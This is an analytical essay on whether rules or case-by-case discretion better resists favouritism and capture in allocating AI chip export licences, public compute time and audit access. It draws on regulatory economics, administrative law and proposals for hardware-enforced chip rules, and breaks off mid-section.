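# Discretion and capture in allocating AI compute, export licences and audit access

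## What is being allocated, and what capture means

Governments and AI companies control several things that many people want and only some can have. A US agency decides which advanced AI chips may go to China. Public programmes choose which researchers get computing time. AI companies decide how much of their models and internal records an outside safety auditor may see. Each decision can follow a test published in advance or rest on someone's judgment of the applicant. Lawyers and economists have long argued over which method leaves more room for favouritism.

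Much of the argument about AI concerns hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained why in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*: data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can detect, count and keep from a buyer, and a few firms dominate key steps in making them. These properties make whoever controls the chips a gatekeeper, meaning the official, panel or company that decides who receives a scarce permission or resource. Sastry and colleagues listed concentration of power among the risks of governing AI by controlling chips.

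### Three scarce goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues licences for chip exports. Scarcity here comes largely from law. Until January 2026 BIS reviewed applications to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless the applicant overcame a strong default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips below certain performance limits. Physical supply matters too, since exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. A successful applicant gains entry to a market that the law otherwise closes. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year after the change, because firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

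Subsidised computing time is scarce in a more ordinary sense, because there are only so many machines. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a US programme led by the National Science Foundation, lends researchers and educators time on computers, some of which outside partners contribute. Its gatekeepers are the reviewers who read the proposals. According to the 2024 version of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants could request any amount, but the pilot would move a good project to a resource with room if its chosen machine could not supply enough. Successful applicants get computing time that they would otherwise have to buy or do without, but no money for the research itself.

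The good allocated in a safety audit is access to an AI company's internal information, and the gatekeeper is usually the company itself, which holds the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the internal records. Access is scarce because each additional reader adds some risk of theft or misuse and because companies have commercial reasons to keep their records private, not because one auditor's access uses up another's. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that giving a company's own auditors the most sensitive technical material carries the highest security risk, but that without it they can offer no assurance about the model itself. An outside auditor who is given access gains fees, standing and knowledge that competitors lack. The company also gains from a favourable verdict, which creates a conflict of interest when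 it pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has an appendix on the risks of this "auditee pays" arrangement and the alternatives to it.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Legal scholars divide commands into rules and standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, explains that a rule attaches a determinate result to specified facts. Under a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, a driver at 66 has broken the law whatever the circumstances. A standard, such as an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to weigh the circumstances. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, writes that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas whoever applies a standard gives it content afterwards.

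In allocation, a categorical rule is a published test that decides eligibility from facts fixed in advance. Case-by-case review is closer to a standard, because the gatekeeper weighs several considerations on each application and nothing determines the outcome beforehand.

Discretion is the range of outcomes a gatekeeper can choose without breaking a binding rule. Under a test in the law review article *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"*, a gatekeeper has discretion if the law still permits more than one choice when the facts are clear. This separates discretion from difficulty in establishing the facts. For example, US export thresholds rest on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip computing power. Establishing whether a chip exceeds a TPP limit may require a laboratory, but once the laboratory has measured the chip, the agency has nothing to decide on that point. The agency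 does have discretion when everyone agrees on the facts but it remains open whether selling a qualifying chip to a particular Chinese buyer serves national security.

Discretion is worth influencing because of rent, the profit a permission brings its holder only because others cannot get it. Rents can be very large. Henderson, in an encyclopedia entry on rent-seeking, reports an estimate that put the rents from Turkey's import licences at about 15 percent of its gross national product. For AI chips, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, offers a rough clue. It reports that in August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. Firms that accept such terms presumably value the permission at more than they give up, though some of that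 value is ordinary profit on a good product, not rent.

### Capture and what resembles it

Capture is the steering of public decisions away from their stated purpose and toward the interests of a regulated or favoured party. This definition adapts one by Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, in which regulation moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward that of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could prove wrong, show that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward the special interest, and show that the special interest acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

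The shift can go in either direction. Older writers worried about firms that obtained regulation to keep competitors out, but Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Corrosive capture is more likely with export controls, since chipmakers want fewer licence refusals. In weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of a regulation, while in strong capture the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced.

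Patronage is the granting of benefits in return for political loyalty, money or personal ties, and the official may well initiate the exchange. Dávid-Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, gives the example of an officeholder who withholds a service until someone pays. Capture, by contrast, can occur without corruption. It often works through gaps in expertise and revolving doors between agency and industry, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out. Carpenter and Moss accept that regulators can slowly come to think like the firms they oversee, but call this capture only if the firms set out to cause it and the public is worse off.

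A company that shows its auditor only flattering records has not captured a public decision unless a regulator or a law relies on the audit's result.

Honest error is the easiest thing to mistake for capture. An agency can set a threshold badly, and a chipmaker can profit from the mistake without having caused it. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the federal commission overseeing railroads would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the industry captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested observer expected this to happen. Similar caution applies to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026),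 which predicts that the largest technology firms will shape the AI rules meant to constrain them because they have concentrated stakes and the public does not. This is a fairly good reason to look for capture, but it shows only that the firms have a motive.

Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard of proof may lead scholars to miss real cases, but they think false alarms are more common. The risk of missing real cases is greater where decisions leave little public record, because evidence of intent is hardest to find there.

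Lawful lobbying is different again, because firms know things that regulators need to know, and sharing that knowledge is legitimate even when it is self-interested. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal notices concerning AI, and the sources they cited, for signs of "information capture", in which regulated parties gain control through the sheer volume and complexity of what they submit. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a route to capture. But their data cover only public submissions, so they cannot rule out influence through private meetings or through how agencies later used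 the comments.

An elected government may also make an open political choice, within the law, to favour domestic firms or sell more chips abroad. Critics who think the choice foolish have not shown that it is capture. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation less likely to count as capture when it comes through elected lawmakers than when a regulator starts it. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests drawing the line by reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This gives a fixed standard for judging the gatekeeper, but it fails when a special interest shaped the statute, because an official who follows the text faithfully will then serve that interest.

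### When influence enters

Influence can therefore enter when officials or legislators write the criteria and when officials apply them. Dávid-Barrett, following Carpenter and Moss, calls the first statutory capture and the second agency capture. The distinction also appears in *Seize the state, seize the day*, where Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann found that some firms in the post-communist economies of the 1990s had shaped the "rules of the game" to their own advantage, with considerable harm to society. Dávid-Barrett regards influence over laws and institutions as more damaging than a corrupt transaction, because a changed rule binds a whole society for years rather than distorting one deal.

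Chip exports involve both moments. Officials first chose the limits in the January 2026 rule, a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which brought the H200 and AMD's MI325X within reach of a licence. They then decide individual applications. The public had no formal chance to comment on the limits, because export control law lets BIS issue such rules without notice and comment. Anything chipmakers told the agency about where to set the limits did not go through the kind of open docket that Tran and colleagues studied. That makes capture harder to check for, though it is not evidence of capture.

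The same split exists in computing programmes, which set their eligibility conditions and focus areas before reviewers read any proposals, and in audits, where the contract defines the scope before the auditor requests any files.

The two moments are also connected, because the people who draft the rules determine how much discretion the gatekeeper has. Dávid-Barrett lists, among the methods of captor groups, writing privatisation and procurement rules so that officials will have wide discretion later.

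### A scale of formats

Formats for allocating scarce goods differ in how much they let the gatekeeper decide once applications arrive. The table lists them from least discretion to most.

| Format | What the gatekeeper still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery or auction | Nothing about merit; chance or the highest bid picks the winner | US auctions of radio spectrum licences |
| Checklist | Whether the applicant meets the listed conditions | Country tiers in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 |
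| Scored competition | How good each proposal is against published criteria | Merit review in the NAIRR pilot |
| Case-by-case review | How to balance several considerations for each applicant | BIS review of H200-class exports to China |
| List of named recipients | Who goes on the list and who comes off | BIS's validated end-user programme |

Auctions can take a long time to arrive. Those for spectrum licences took 67 years, according to the title of a history by Thomas Hazlett that Carpenter and Moss cite. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the second Trump administration rescinded, sorted countries into three groups. Buyers in the top group, which the Congressional Research Service describes as the United States and 18 partners, needed no licence, so location alone decided their access. The middle group faced quotas and pre-approval of data centres, so the rule as a whole was less of a checklist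 than its top tier. The NAIRR Pilot asked for a three-page proposal addressing set criteria. Its reviewers judged merit and, as far as the published answers show, used no points formula, which puts the pilot toward the discretionary end of its row.

The rows are ranked by the gatekeeper's freedom, and lists belong in the bottom row because the gatekeeper chooses who is on them, even though being listed is predictable for a company. Companies in the validated end-user programme, for example, can receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence each time. But in September 2025, the Congressional Research Service reports, BIS removed the Chinese facilities of Samsung and SK Hynix from the programme, with effect from the end of that year.

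Real schemes also mix formats. The requirements of the January 2026 rule resemble a checklist, because a chip must fall below the numerical limits and the exporter must supply a series of certifications, but meeting them earns only a case-by-case review. Under the formats near the top of the table, people still make choices, but at an earlier stage, such as when they pick the 18 partner countries or decide who may bid in an auction. Limiting discretion in how rules are applied protects against influence at that stage but does little, on its own, to prevent influence on how they are drafted.

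There are three main positions on how to limit favouritism. Advocates of fixed rules hold that gatekeepers should apply published categorical tests, because officials with little discretion have few favours to trade. Defenders of individual judgment hold that no test written in advance can anticipate the cases that matter most, so officials should decide each application on its merits and answer for their reasons. A third camp would change who chooses and how, through auctions, lotteries or independent panels, arguing that a gatekeeper with a stake in the result can abuse both fixed rules and individual judgment.

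## The case for fixed rules

The case for fixed rules is that a permission is valuable to whoever holds it, and that when an official has discretion over who gets one, each applicant can do something to improve its odds. A published test removes most of that opportunity and lets rivals and courts notice when an official departs from it. The argument does not assume that officials are corrupt. No single writer made the whole argument. Economists supplied the first half in the 1970s and the lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis supplied much of the second, though not all of them concluded that rules should be fixed.

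### Why permissions attract influence

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The state can compel people, which no firm can lawfully do, and firms use that power to their advantage. A politically powerful industry will generally prefer controlling entry to its market over receiving a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. Stigler reported that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled entry to the US airline industry, had not allowed in one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

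Voters rarely prevent capture. Stigler put the cost of US oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year, but no individual paid enough of it to make the quotas worth studying, while the oil companies had every reason to defend them. He therefore saw little point in criticising regulators. Economists had long complained that the Interstate Commerce Commission favoured the railroads, but Stigler thought only a change in its political support and in the commissioners' rewards would make a difference. Advocates of fixed rules similarly argue that reducing what officials can give away is more reliable than hoping for better officials. Fixed rules can still favour particular firms, as the oil quotas did by following a fixed scale that was generous to small refiners.

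Stigler's article became the standard reference on capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture". He also overclaimed, as a later assessment in ProMarket argues. His statistical evidence was modest, since more than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant when he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws sooner. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes a later, less absolute version of the thesis by the economist Sam Peltzman. A weaker version is enough to support the case for fixed rules, which assumes only that firms pursue valuable permissions when they can.

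Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, estimated the value of such permissions. Her figure for Turkey, the 15 percent of gross national product mentioned earlier, rests on a sample of about a tenth of the country's imports in 1968. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50 percent markup, Krueger attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the import licences. A rougher calculation for India in 1964 put rents of all kinds at 7.3 percent of national income.

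She also showed what competition for these rents costs. In her model, people leave farming to chase import licences until the average return from importing and licence-seeking together falls to the farm wage. At that point the total rent R satisfies

R = w × L

where w is the farm wage and L is the amount of labour that goes into seeking licences and not into farming or handling imports. The rent is then a rough measure of what the country loses, since those people could have been growing food.

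### What discretion is worth to an applicant

Suppose a licence lets a firm sell 10,000 chips and earn $5,000 more on each than it otherwise could. The licence is then worth $50 million to the firm. If hiring a well-connected lobbyist or offering an official a job could raise the chance of approval from 40 to 60 percent, the increase would be worth $10 million, and the firm would profit from spending anything less than that to get it.

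In general, influence is worth the change it makes in the probability of approval, multiplied by the value of the licence. A fixed test reduces that change but not the value of the licence. The table applies this formula to the same $50 million licence, using invented percentages. The last row assumes that an official can occasionally be persuaded to break the rule.

| Situation | Chance without influence | Chance with influence | Value of the influence |
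|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | 40% | 60% | $10 million |
| Fixed test, applicant qualifies | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
| Fixed test, applicant does not qualify | 0% | 5% | $2.5 million, less any expected penalty |

Under a fixed rule, a firm that meets the criteria is entitled to approval and does not need to bribe an official to get it. The firm is also harder to extort, because an official who threatens to refuse its application is threatening to break the rule, and the firm can complain to a superior or a court. Under case-by-case review, an official can nearly always find a respectable reason to refuse, so the threat is more credible and the firm may decide to pay.

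Fixed rules do not stop firms from spending money to get licences. Krueger described three ways of handing out import licences. Where governments allotted them in proportion to factory capacity, as India did, firms had a reason to build plant they did not need. Where governments divided them in proportion to applications, too many small importers entered the market. Where officials decided, firms could do all this and also gain from trips to the capital, bribes, or hiring officials' relatives. A formula therefore moves some of the spending from influencing officials to qualifying. A chipmaker might redesign a product to fall just under a performance limit, or lobby to move the limit, which is a separate problem. Redesign can be wasteful, and the limit may fit some cases badly, but neither lets an official trade favours over an individual application.

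In Krueger's view, a government that restricts who may compete for licences visibly favours somebody, while one that lets everybody compete looks fairer but wastes more. Someone who cares mainly about favouritism can accept the extra waste, but it is a real drawback of their position.

### Officials who can hide what they know

Discretion is more dangerous when the official knows things that nobody else does. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a legislature that relies on an agency to regulate a firm. The agency sometimes learns that the firm's costs are low. If it reports this, the legislature pays the firm less; otherwise, the firm keeps the difference. The agency can conceal evidence but cannot invent it, so it can sell the firm only its silence, and the firm will pay up to the amount that disclosure would cost it.

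The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting, but the reward has to outweigh whatever the firm can offer. It can also reduce what the firm gains from the agency's silence. In the model, it does this by paying the firm closer to its actual costs. This weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs, but the legislature accepts the less efficient contract because a more efficient one would give the firm too much reason to corrupt the agency. Laffont and Tirole also found that an interest group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, which in their model means regulation that leaves the legislature poorly informed. This is because the agency can only help a group by hiding information, which is no use to a group that wants it disclosed.

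Advocates of fixed rules can use this reasoning, although the model concerns payments to a regulated firm rather than export licences. Suppose an export agency has evidence that a Chinese buyer plans to pass chips on to a military laboratory. If approval depends on who the buyer is, suppressing that evidence could be worth the whole $50 million to the seller. Under a rule based only on the chip's total processing performance, the evidence has no bearing on the licence, so nobody will pay to suppress it. The drawback is that the agency then ignores something it ought to care about. The model therefore supports rules that rest on facts outsiders can check. It gives much less support to a published rule such as "no military end users", because applying it still depends on what the agency chooses to reveal.

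### Confining discretion

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, gave the legal version of the argument in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He thought officials most often treated individuals unjustly where they had the most discretion, in decisions that seldom reached a court, such as whether to prosecute someone. He proposed confining, structuring and checking discretion. Confining it means setting limits on it, chiefly by writing rules. Structuring it means controlling how officials act within those limits, through published policies, findings, reasons and precedents. Checking it means having another official or a court review the decision.

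Davis objected only to unnecessary discretion and accepted that officials would always need some. He did not expect legislatures to set the limits. He wanted agencies to write their own rules and to start early, even if the first rules settled only a few hypothetical cases. An export agency following this advice might announce how it would treat an order of a certain size from a certain kind of buyer, then add examples as it gained experience. This is more modest than replacing judgment with a checklist, and it answers part of the complaint that agencies cannot write good rules about a technology they do not yet understand.

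### Rules for AI, and rules inside the chip

Dickinson applies the worry about discretion to AI law. No agency can pursue every violation, and Dickinson argues that an agency can choose its cases to protect allies and punish enemies. He expects this to be worse in fast-moving fields, where uncertainty about the facts gives regulators more discretion. His main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers. Its ban on "exceeding authorized access" could be read to cover an employee who checked personal email at work, which gave prosecutors a huge choice of targets until the Supreme Court narrowed the phrase in 2021. However, Dickinson only partly supports fixed rules. He would rather have courts apply old, general laws than have agencies write new ones, and he thinks detailed rules about a technology go out of date faster than broad standards do.

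A rule can be fixed more literally by building it into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. This processor could enforce a set of rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. The same rules would normally bind every user, so whoever wrote them could not easily use them against one company. If even a hostile buyer could not make a chip break the rules, governments would also have less need to choose who may buy chips.

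Someone would still have to write the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a later part of the same proposal, describes a basic arrangement in which every member of a small group of major states must sign a change before the chips will accept it. Each update would expire after a period such as three months, and a majority could extend the existing rules if the group failed to agree on new ones. No single government could then rewrite the rules to suit itself. But the state most willing to take risks could block any tightening, and agreement might come too slowly to keep up with the technology.

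Even so, Petrie and colleagues sometimes want to restore discretion. A chip can record a computation but not its purpose, and a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. An authority may therefore need to act against a particular user on evidence that the chip cannot detect. For this they suggest operating licences, cryptographic permits that a chip would need to carry out a very large training run, or perhaps to run at all. A developer might earn one by passing an audit. The licences would have to expire, because an owner could block a command to stop the chip but could not forge a renewal.

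Such licences would bring back the gatekeeper, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that they would give a government substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse. One safeguard is to accept a licence from any one of several states, so that a chip would shut down only if all of them refused. Another is a baseline of computation that no authority could take away, such as small clusters of chips or models already approved as safe.

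The complete design does not exist yet. In its original version, the chip itself would have enforced every rule and reported nothing to any authority. Petrie and colleagues think that version is probably infeasible, at least at first. They doubt that engineers can define safety precisely enough for a chip to check it, and they see little guarantee that those who set the rules would agree to limit their own power. Some discretion therefore remains even in a scheme designed to need as little of it as possible, mainly because the chip lacks information that a person might have.

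### When officials break or waive the rule

One objection to fixed rules is that officials still have to enforce them. An official can approve a chip that fails the test, or waive the test for a friend.

Advocates of fixed rules can answer the first half fairly well, because their argument doesn't require an unbreakable rule. A rival can show that an official broke a fixed test by knowing only what the official approved and how the chip performs, whereas showing that an official abused case-by-case review means proving that the official weighed the considerations dishonestly, when honest people might have weighed them the same way. A rival that lost the sale also has a strong motive to check. In a companion paper on regulatory institutions, Laffont and Tirole (1988) considered hearings in which advocacy groups can challenge a regulator's proposal, and found that which mandate is better for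 a regulator depends partly on how effective these watchdogs are.

Outside oversight of chip export licensing is weak. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally keeps licensing information confidential and exempts licensing decisions from the ordinary form of judicial review. A rival may never learn that BIS approved a forbidden sale, and could do little in court if it did. A clear limit still lets a congressional investigator or a whistleblower ask simply whether a sale exceeded it, but the claim that rivals and courts will catch deviations is much more convincing where the decision-maker publishes its decisions as well as its test.

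Waivers are a harder problem, because an open-ended power to waive a rule is a form of discretion. If influence can raise a failing applicant's chance of a waiver from zero to 20 percent, it is again worth $10 million, as under case-by-case review. Davis had the same concern about leniency, because an official who can spare one person can also refuse to spare the next. A consistent advocate of fixed rules would therefore write the exceptions as rules too, so that anyone who meets the stated conditions gets a waiver, and would publish the recipients' names. If a case fits none of the exceptions, the agency would have to refuse it or change the rule for every applicant.

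## The case for judging each application

Defenders of individual judgment expect cases that fit none of a rule's exceptions to be common, and to include many of the most important ones. Unlike an official bound by a fixed test, one who can consider the buyer, the quantity and the likely use can refuse a dangerous sale that meets the published limits, or approve a harmless one that doesn't. Few of them deny that officials will sometimes play favourites. They argue that repeatedly applying a badly fitting rule can do more damage than favouritism.

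### Where rules misfire

Rules use something easy to measure as a stand-in for what the government cares about. Most bans are both over-inclusive, because they catch some harmless cases, and under-inclusive, because they miss some harmful ones.

An export rule might refuse every chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more and license every chip below that. A Chinese university that wanted 500 chips rated at 22,000 for weather forecasting would get none, although its order would total only 11 million units of TPP. A company with links to the Chinese armed forces could buy 100,000 chips rated at 20,000, a total of 2 billion units, or about 180 times as much. If the agency added a limit on quantity, it would have to deal with buyers who split an order among subsidiaries, and then with buyers who rent the chips through a cloud provider. The January 2026 export rule avoids this result because chips below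 its limits still go through individual review.

Applicants also adapt to thresholds, as chipmakers have done with US export limits. The maker of the 22,000 chip could lower its rating to 20,900 by disabling about 5 percent of its processing units, and still sell nearly the same product. An official who asks whether a chip would help a military programme can treat the two versions alike, so the redesign gains the firm much less. But this discretion also creates uncertainty, because a firm with a legitimate design cannot know whether an official will approve the chip before it spends the money to develop it.

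Rapid technical change also makes fixed limits outdated. Better software lets the same chip do more, so a limit gradually becomes too loose. Meanwhile, ordinary chips get faster, and a limit that once covered only the most advanced hardware starts to cover everyday equipment. An agency can revise the limit, but until it does, officials have to apply one they know is wrong.

Sunstein (1995) makes a more constructive case for judgment in *Problems with Rules*. He accepts that rules have advantages, especially that people who disagree about much else can still agree on what a rule requires. Two officials who disagree about how dangerous Chinese AI is might still agree on whether a chip exceeds a limit. But Sunstein thinks the rule of law includes some attention to the particulars of a case, and some making of law when applying it. He defends casuistry, which means reasoning by comparing concrete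 cases. An export agency working this way would decide one order, give its reasons, and then ask whether the next order resembled it in the respects that mattered. Each decision would leave the agency a little less free in the next, because it would have to explain any change of course. Outsiders can hold an agency to this only if they can read its earlier decisions, which the confidentiality of US export licensing mostly prevents.

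In a later article about the Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor, *Problems with Minimalism*, Sunstein argues that narrow rulings tied closely to the facts impose heavy burdens on whoever has to decide next, and may well produce more errors. He concludes that a general preference for narrow rulings is no more defensible than a general preference for rules. In export licensing, that burden would fall on exporters and junior officials, who would have to guess what a string of individual approvals implied for the order in front of them.

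### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow's test for choosing between rules and standards depends mostly on cost. Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers have to work out the right treatment before any case arises. Standards cost more to use, because every applicant has to predict what the gatekeeper will do, and the gatekeeper has to work out the right treatment each time. A rule is written once but used in every case it covers, so rules tend to cost less overall where similar cases come up often.

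If F is the extra cost of writing a rule, s the cost of a decision under a standard and r the cost of a decision under the rule, then the rule pays for itself after N decisions, where

N = F / (s − r)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the research and consultation behind a good rule cost $6 million. Each decision under the rule costs $10,000, while each decision under case-by-case review costs $50,000, including the applicant's lawyers. The rule saves $40,000 per decision, so it breaks even after 150 decisions. At the 100 additional applications a year that BIS expected after its January 2026 change, that would take 18 months. If changes in the technology make the rule obsolete within a year, the savings never cover the $6 million.

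The 150 decisions also have to be alike. If applications fall into five kinds, and each kind needs its own $6 million of research, then each kind arrives about 20 times a year and its part of the rule takes seven and a half years to break even. Large orders weaken the case for a rule further. A $50,000 review is 0.1 percent of a licence worth $50 million to the seller, and a mistake about an order of that size could matter a great deal, so the government can afford to look closely. Kaplow's reasoning therefore most favours judgment when applications are few, large and dissimilar. This comparison of costs leaves out that applicants also gain most from influencing the official under those conditions.

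Kaplow's analysis gives less support to the complaint that rules fit badly. He separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided, and the encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) does the same. People who call rules over-inclusive are often comparing a simple rule with a complicated standard. A sufficiently detailed rule could take account of the buyer, quantity, location and use, and reach much the same results as a careful official. An official with 200 files to review may apply a subtle standard crudely. On this view, a rule fits badly because somebody decided that more detail was not worth the effort. Anyone who defends case-by-case judgment on AI chips has to argue that the detailed rule would still take too much effort to write, presumably because nobody yet knows what it should contain.

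### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They address what governments should require of developers, rather than who should get chips or grants of computing time. A principle might require developers to make their systems safe and secure, while a rule might require them to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor developers' compliance, and urgently building up regulators' capacity. They expect the regime to become more rule-based over time.

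They do not want every requirement to start out vague, and they think some could already be rules. For each of nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security controls for model weights and the reporting of vulnerabilities, they ask how specific the requirement should be allowed to get and who should specify it.

Schuett and colleagues' recommendation depends on seven assumptions. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly, and many safety practices are still new. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives diverge from the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and information, though they are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Finally, developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues concede that a more rules-heavy approach might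 be better if these assumptions are wrong.

Two of the assumptions together would make capture fairly easy. A regulator that knows little, facing companies whose interests differ from the public's, will be tempted to accept the companies' own account of what "safe" means. The oversight and the new expertise are therefore essential to the proposal. The assumption about uncertainty also does not fit some kinds of allocation well. A large AI developer can pay lawyers to predict what an official will decide, whereas a university researcher applying for computing time probably cannot.

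The sequence does transfer to AI. An agency can judge early cases one at a time and write rules once it sees a pattern. Davis wanted agencies to write rules sooner. The difference matters because an agency that likes its discretion has little reason to say it is ready to write rules. A legislature could set a deadline for the agency to publish its criteria.

### A biased expert against a crude rule

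Economists have a model for comparing favouritism with crude categories. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces it to Bengt Holmström, who described in the 1970s and 1980s how an expert with many options can make good use of what they know but can also pursue their own aims. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) studies the case where the person who needs the information cannot pay for it. Governments are usually in this position, since they do not pay licensing officers a bonus for each honest decision.

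Suppose each applicant has a merit x, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the ideal grant equals x. In a computing programme, x might be the share of the requested time that a project deserves. If the applicant receives g, the public loses (g − x)², so one big error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. The official sees x perfectly but favours applicants by an amount b, so each receives x + b and the public loses b² on every application.

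A rule cannot take account of x directly. It sorts applicants into n equal categories using published facts and gives everyone in a category the grant that would suit its midpoint. Each category has a width of 1/n, and the average squared distance from the middle of an interval is its width squared divided by 12, which makes the loss

1 / (12n²)

A rule with one category gives everyone 0.5, and the loss is 0.0833. With two categories the grants are 0.25 and 0.75, and the loss falls to 0.0208. An official with bias b does better than a rule with n categories when b² is less than 1/(12n²), that is, when b is below 0.289/n. The official therefore does better than a two-category rule only if the bias is below 0.144.

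The government could also let the official grant anything up to a cap. An official with bias b hits a cap of c whenever an applicant's merit is above c − b. The best cap equals the average merit of the applicants it affects, and solving for that gives c = 1 − b. Applicants with merit below 1 − 2b still receive x + b, at a cost of b² each. The remaining applicants, a share of 2b, all receive 1 − b, at an average cost of b²/3. Adding the two groups together gives a loss of

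b² − (4/3)b³

The table compares these arrangements at two levels of bias. The last row combines them. Published facts determine which of two categories each applicant belongs to, and the official then chooses a grant under that category's cap.

| Who decides | Loss when b = 0.1 | Loss when b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Official with no limit | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| Official with the best cap | 0.0087 | 0.0293 |
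| Two-category rule | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| Two categories, with a capped official in each | 0.0073 | 0.0187 |

The official does better than the two-category rule when the bias b is 0.1, even without a cap, but worse when b is 0.2, even with one. Doubling the bias quadruples the uncapped loss, so a fairly small disagreement about how biased officials are can reverse the conclusion. A cap only slightly raises the bias at which the rule starts to do better, from 0.144 to about 0.163.

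Part of the case for judging each application is that caps hurt strong applicants. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) points out that, under the best cap on a single decision, the official and the government would both prefer to give the strongest applicants more than the cap allows. With b at 0.2, the cap is 0.8, so an applicant who deserves the full 1 gets 0.8. Once b reaches 0.5, the best cap is also 0.5 and the official always grants the maximum. The loss is then 0.0833, the same as if everyone received the same grant with no official involved.

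The number of categories matters as much as the bias. At b = 0.1, a three-category rule has a loss of 0.0093, which is lower than the uncapped official's and slightly higher than the capped official's. A fourth category reduces the loss to 0.0052, lower than either official's. Anyone who defends judging each application must therefore believe that officials are only slightly biased, or that nobody can yet devise more than two or three categories that track merit reliably. The second belief is fairly plausible for a new technology with dissimilar applicants, and the assumptions in Schuett and colleagues' proposal roughly imply it.

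The last row of the table does best at both levels of bias. The two-category rule works only because anybody can verify which half an applicant belongs in. If so, the government can keep this information and still use the official's knowledge within each half. That knowledge helps until b reaches half the width of a category, here 0.25. So even where the model supports judgment, it does not support unlimited judgment.

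The government might do better with a more elaborate menu of permitted grants than with a simple cap. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) applies a result by Alonso and Matouschek, who found a condition on the official's bias under which the best menu contains no decision, a single decision or one unbroken range, so leaving gaps in the range does not help. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* describes a much more general model, by Khodabakhsh and colleagues, in which finding the best menu is computationally hard. A simple threshold still achieves at least half of the best possible result if the official's bias meets a further condition. The paper also cites a model by Ambrus and Egorov in which the government makes certain choices more burdensome for the official. An agency might do this by requiring a longer written justification for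 a larger grant.

### Taking advice without giving up the decision

A minister might prefer to hear the official's recommendation and keep the final say. But an official who expects the minister to discount a recommendation will exaggerate it, so the minister cannot believe an exact figure. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) compared dispute-resolution procedures in a classic model of this situation, with the same uniformly distributed merit and squared losses.

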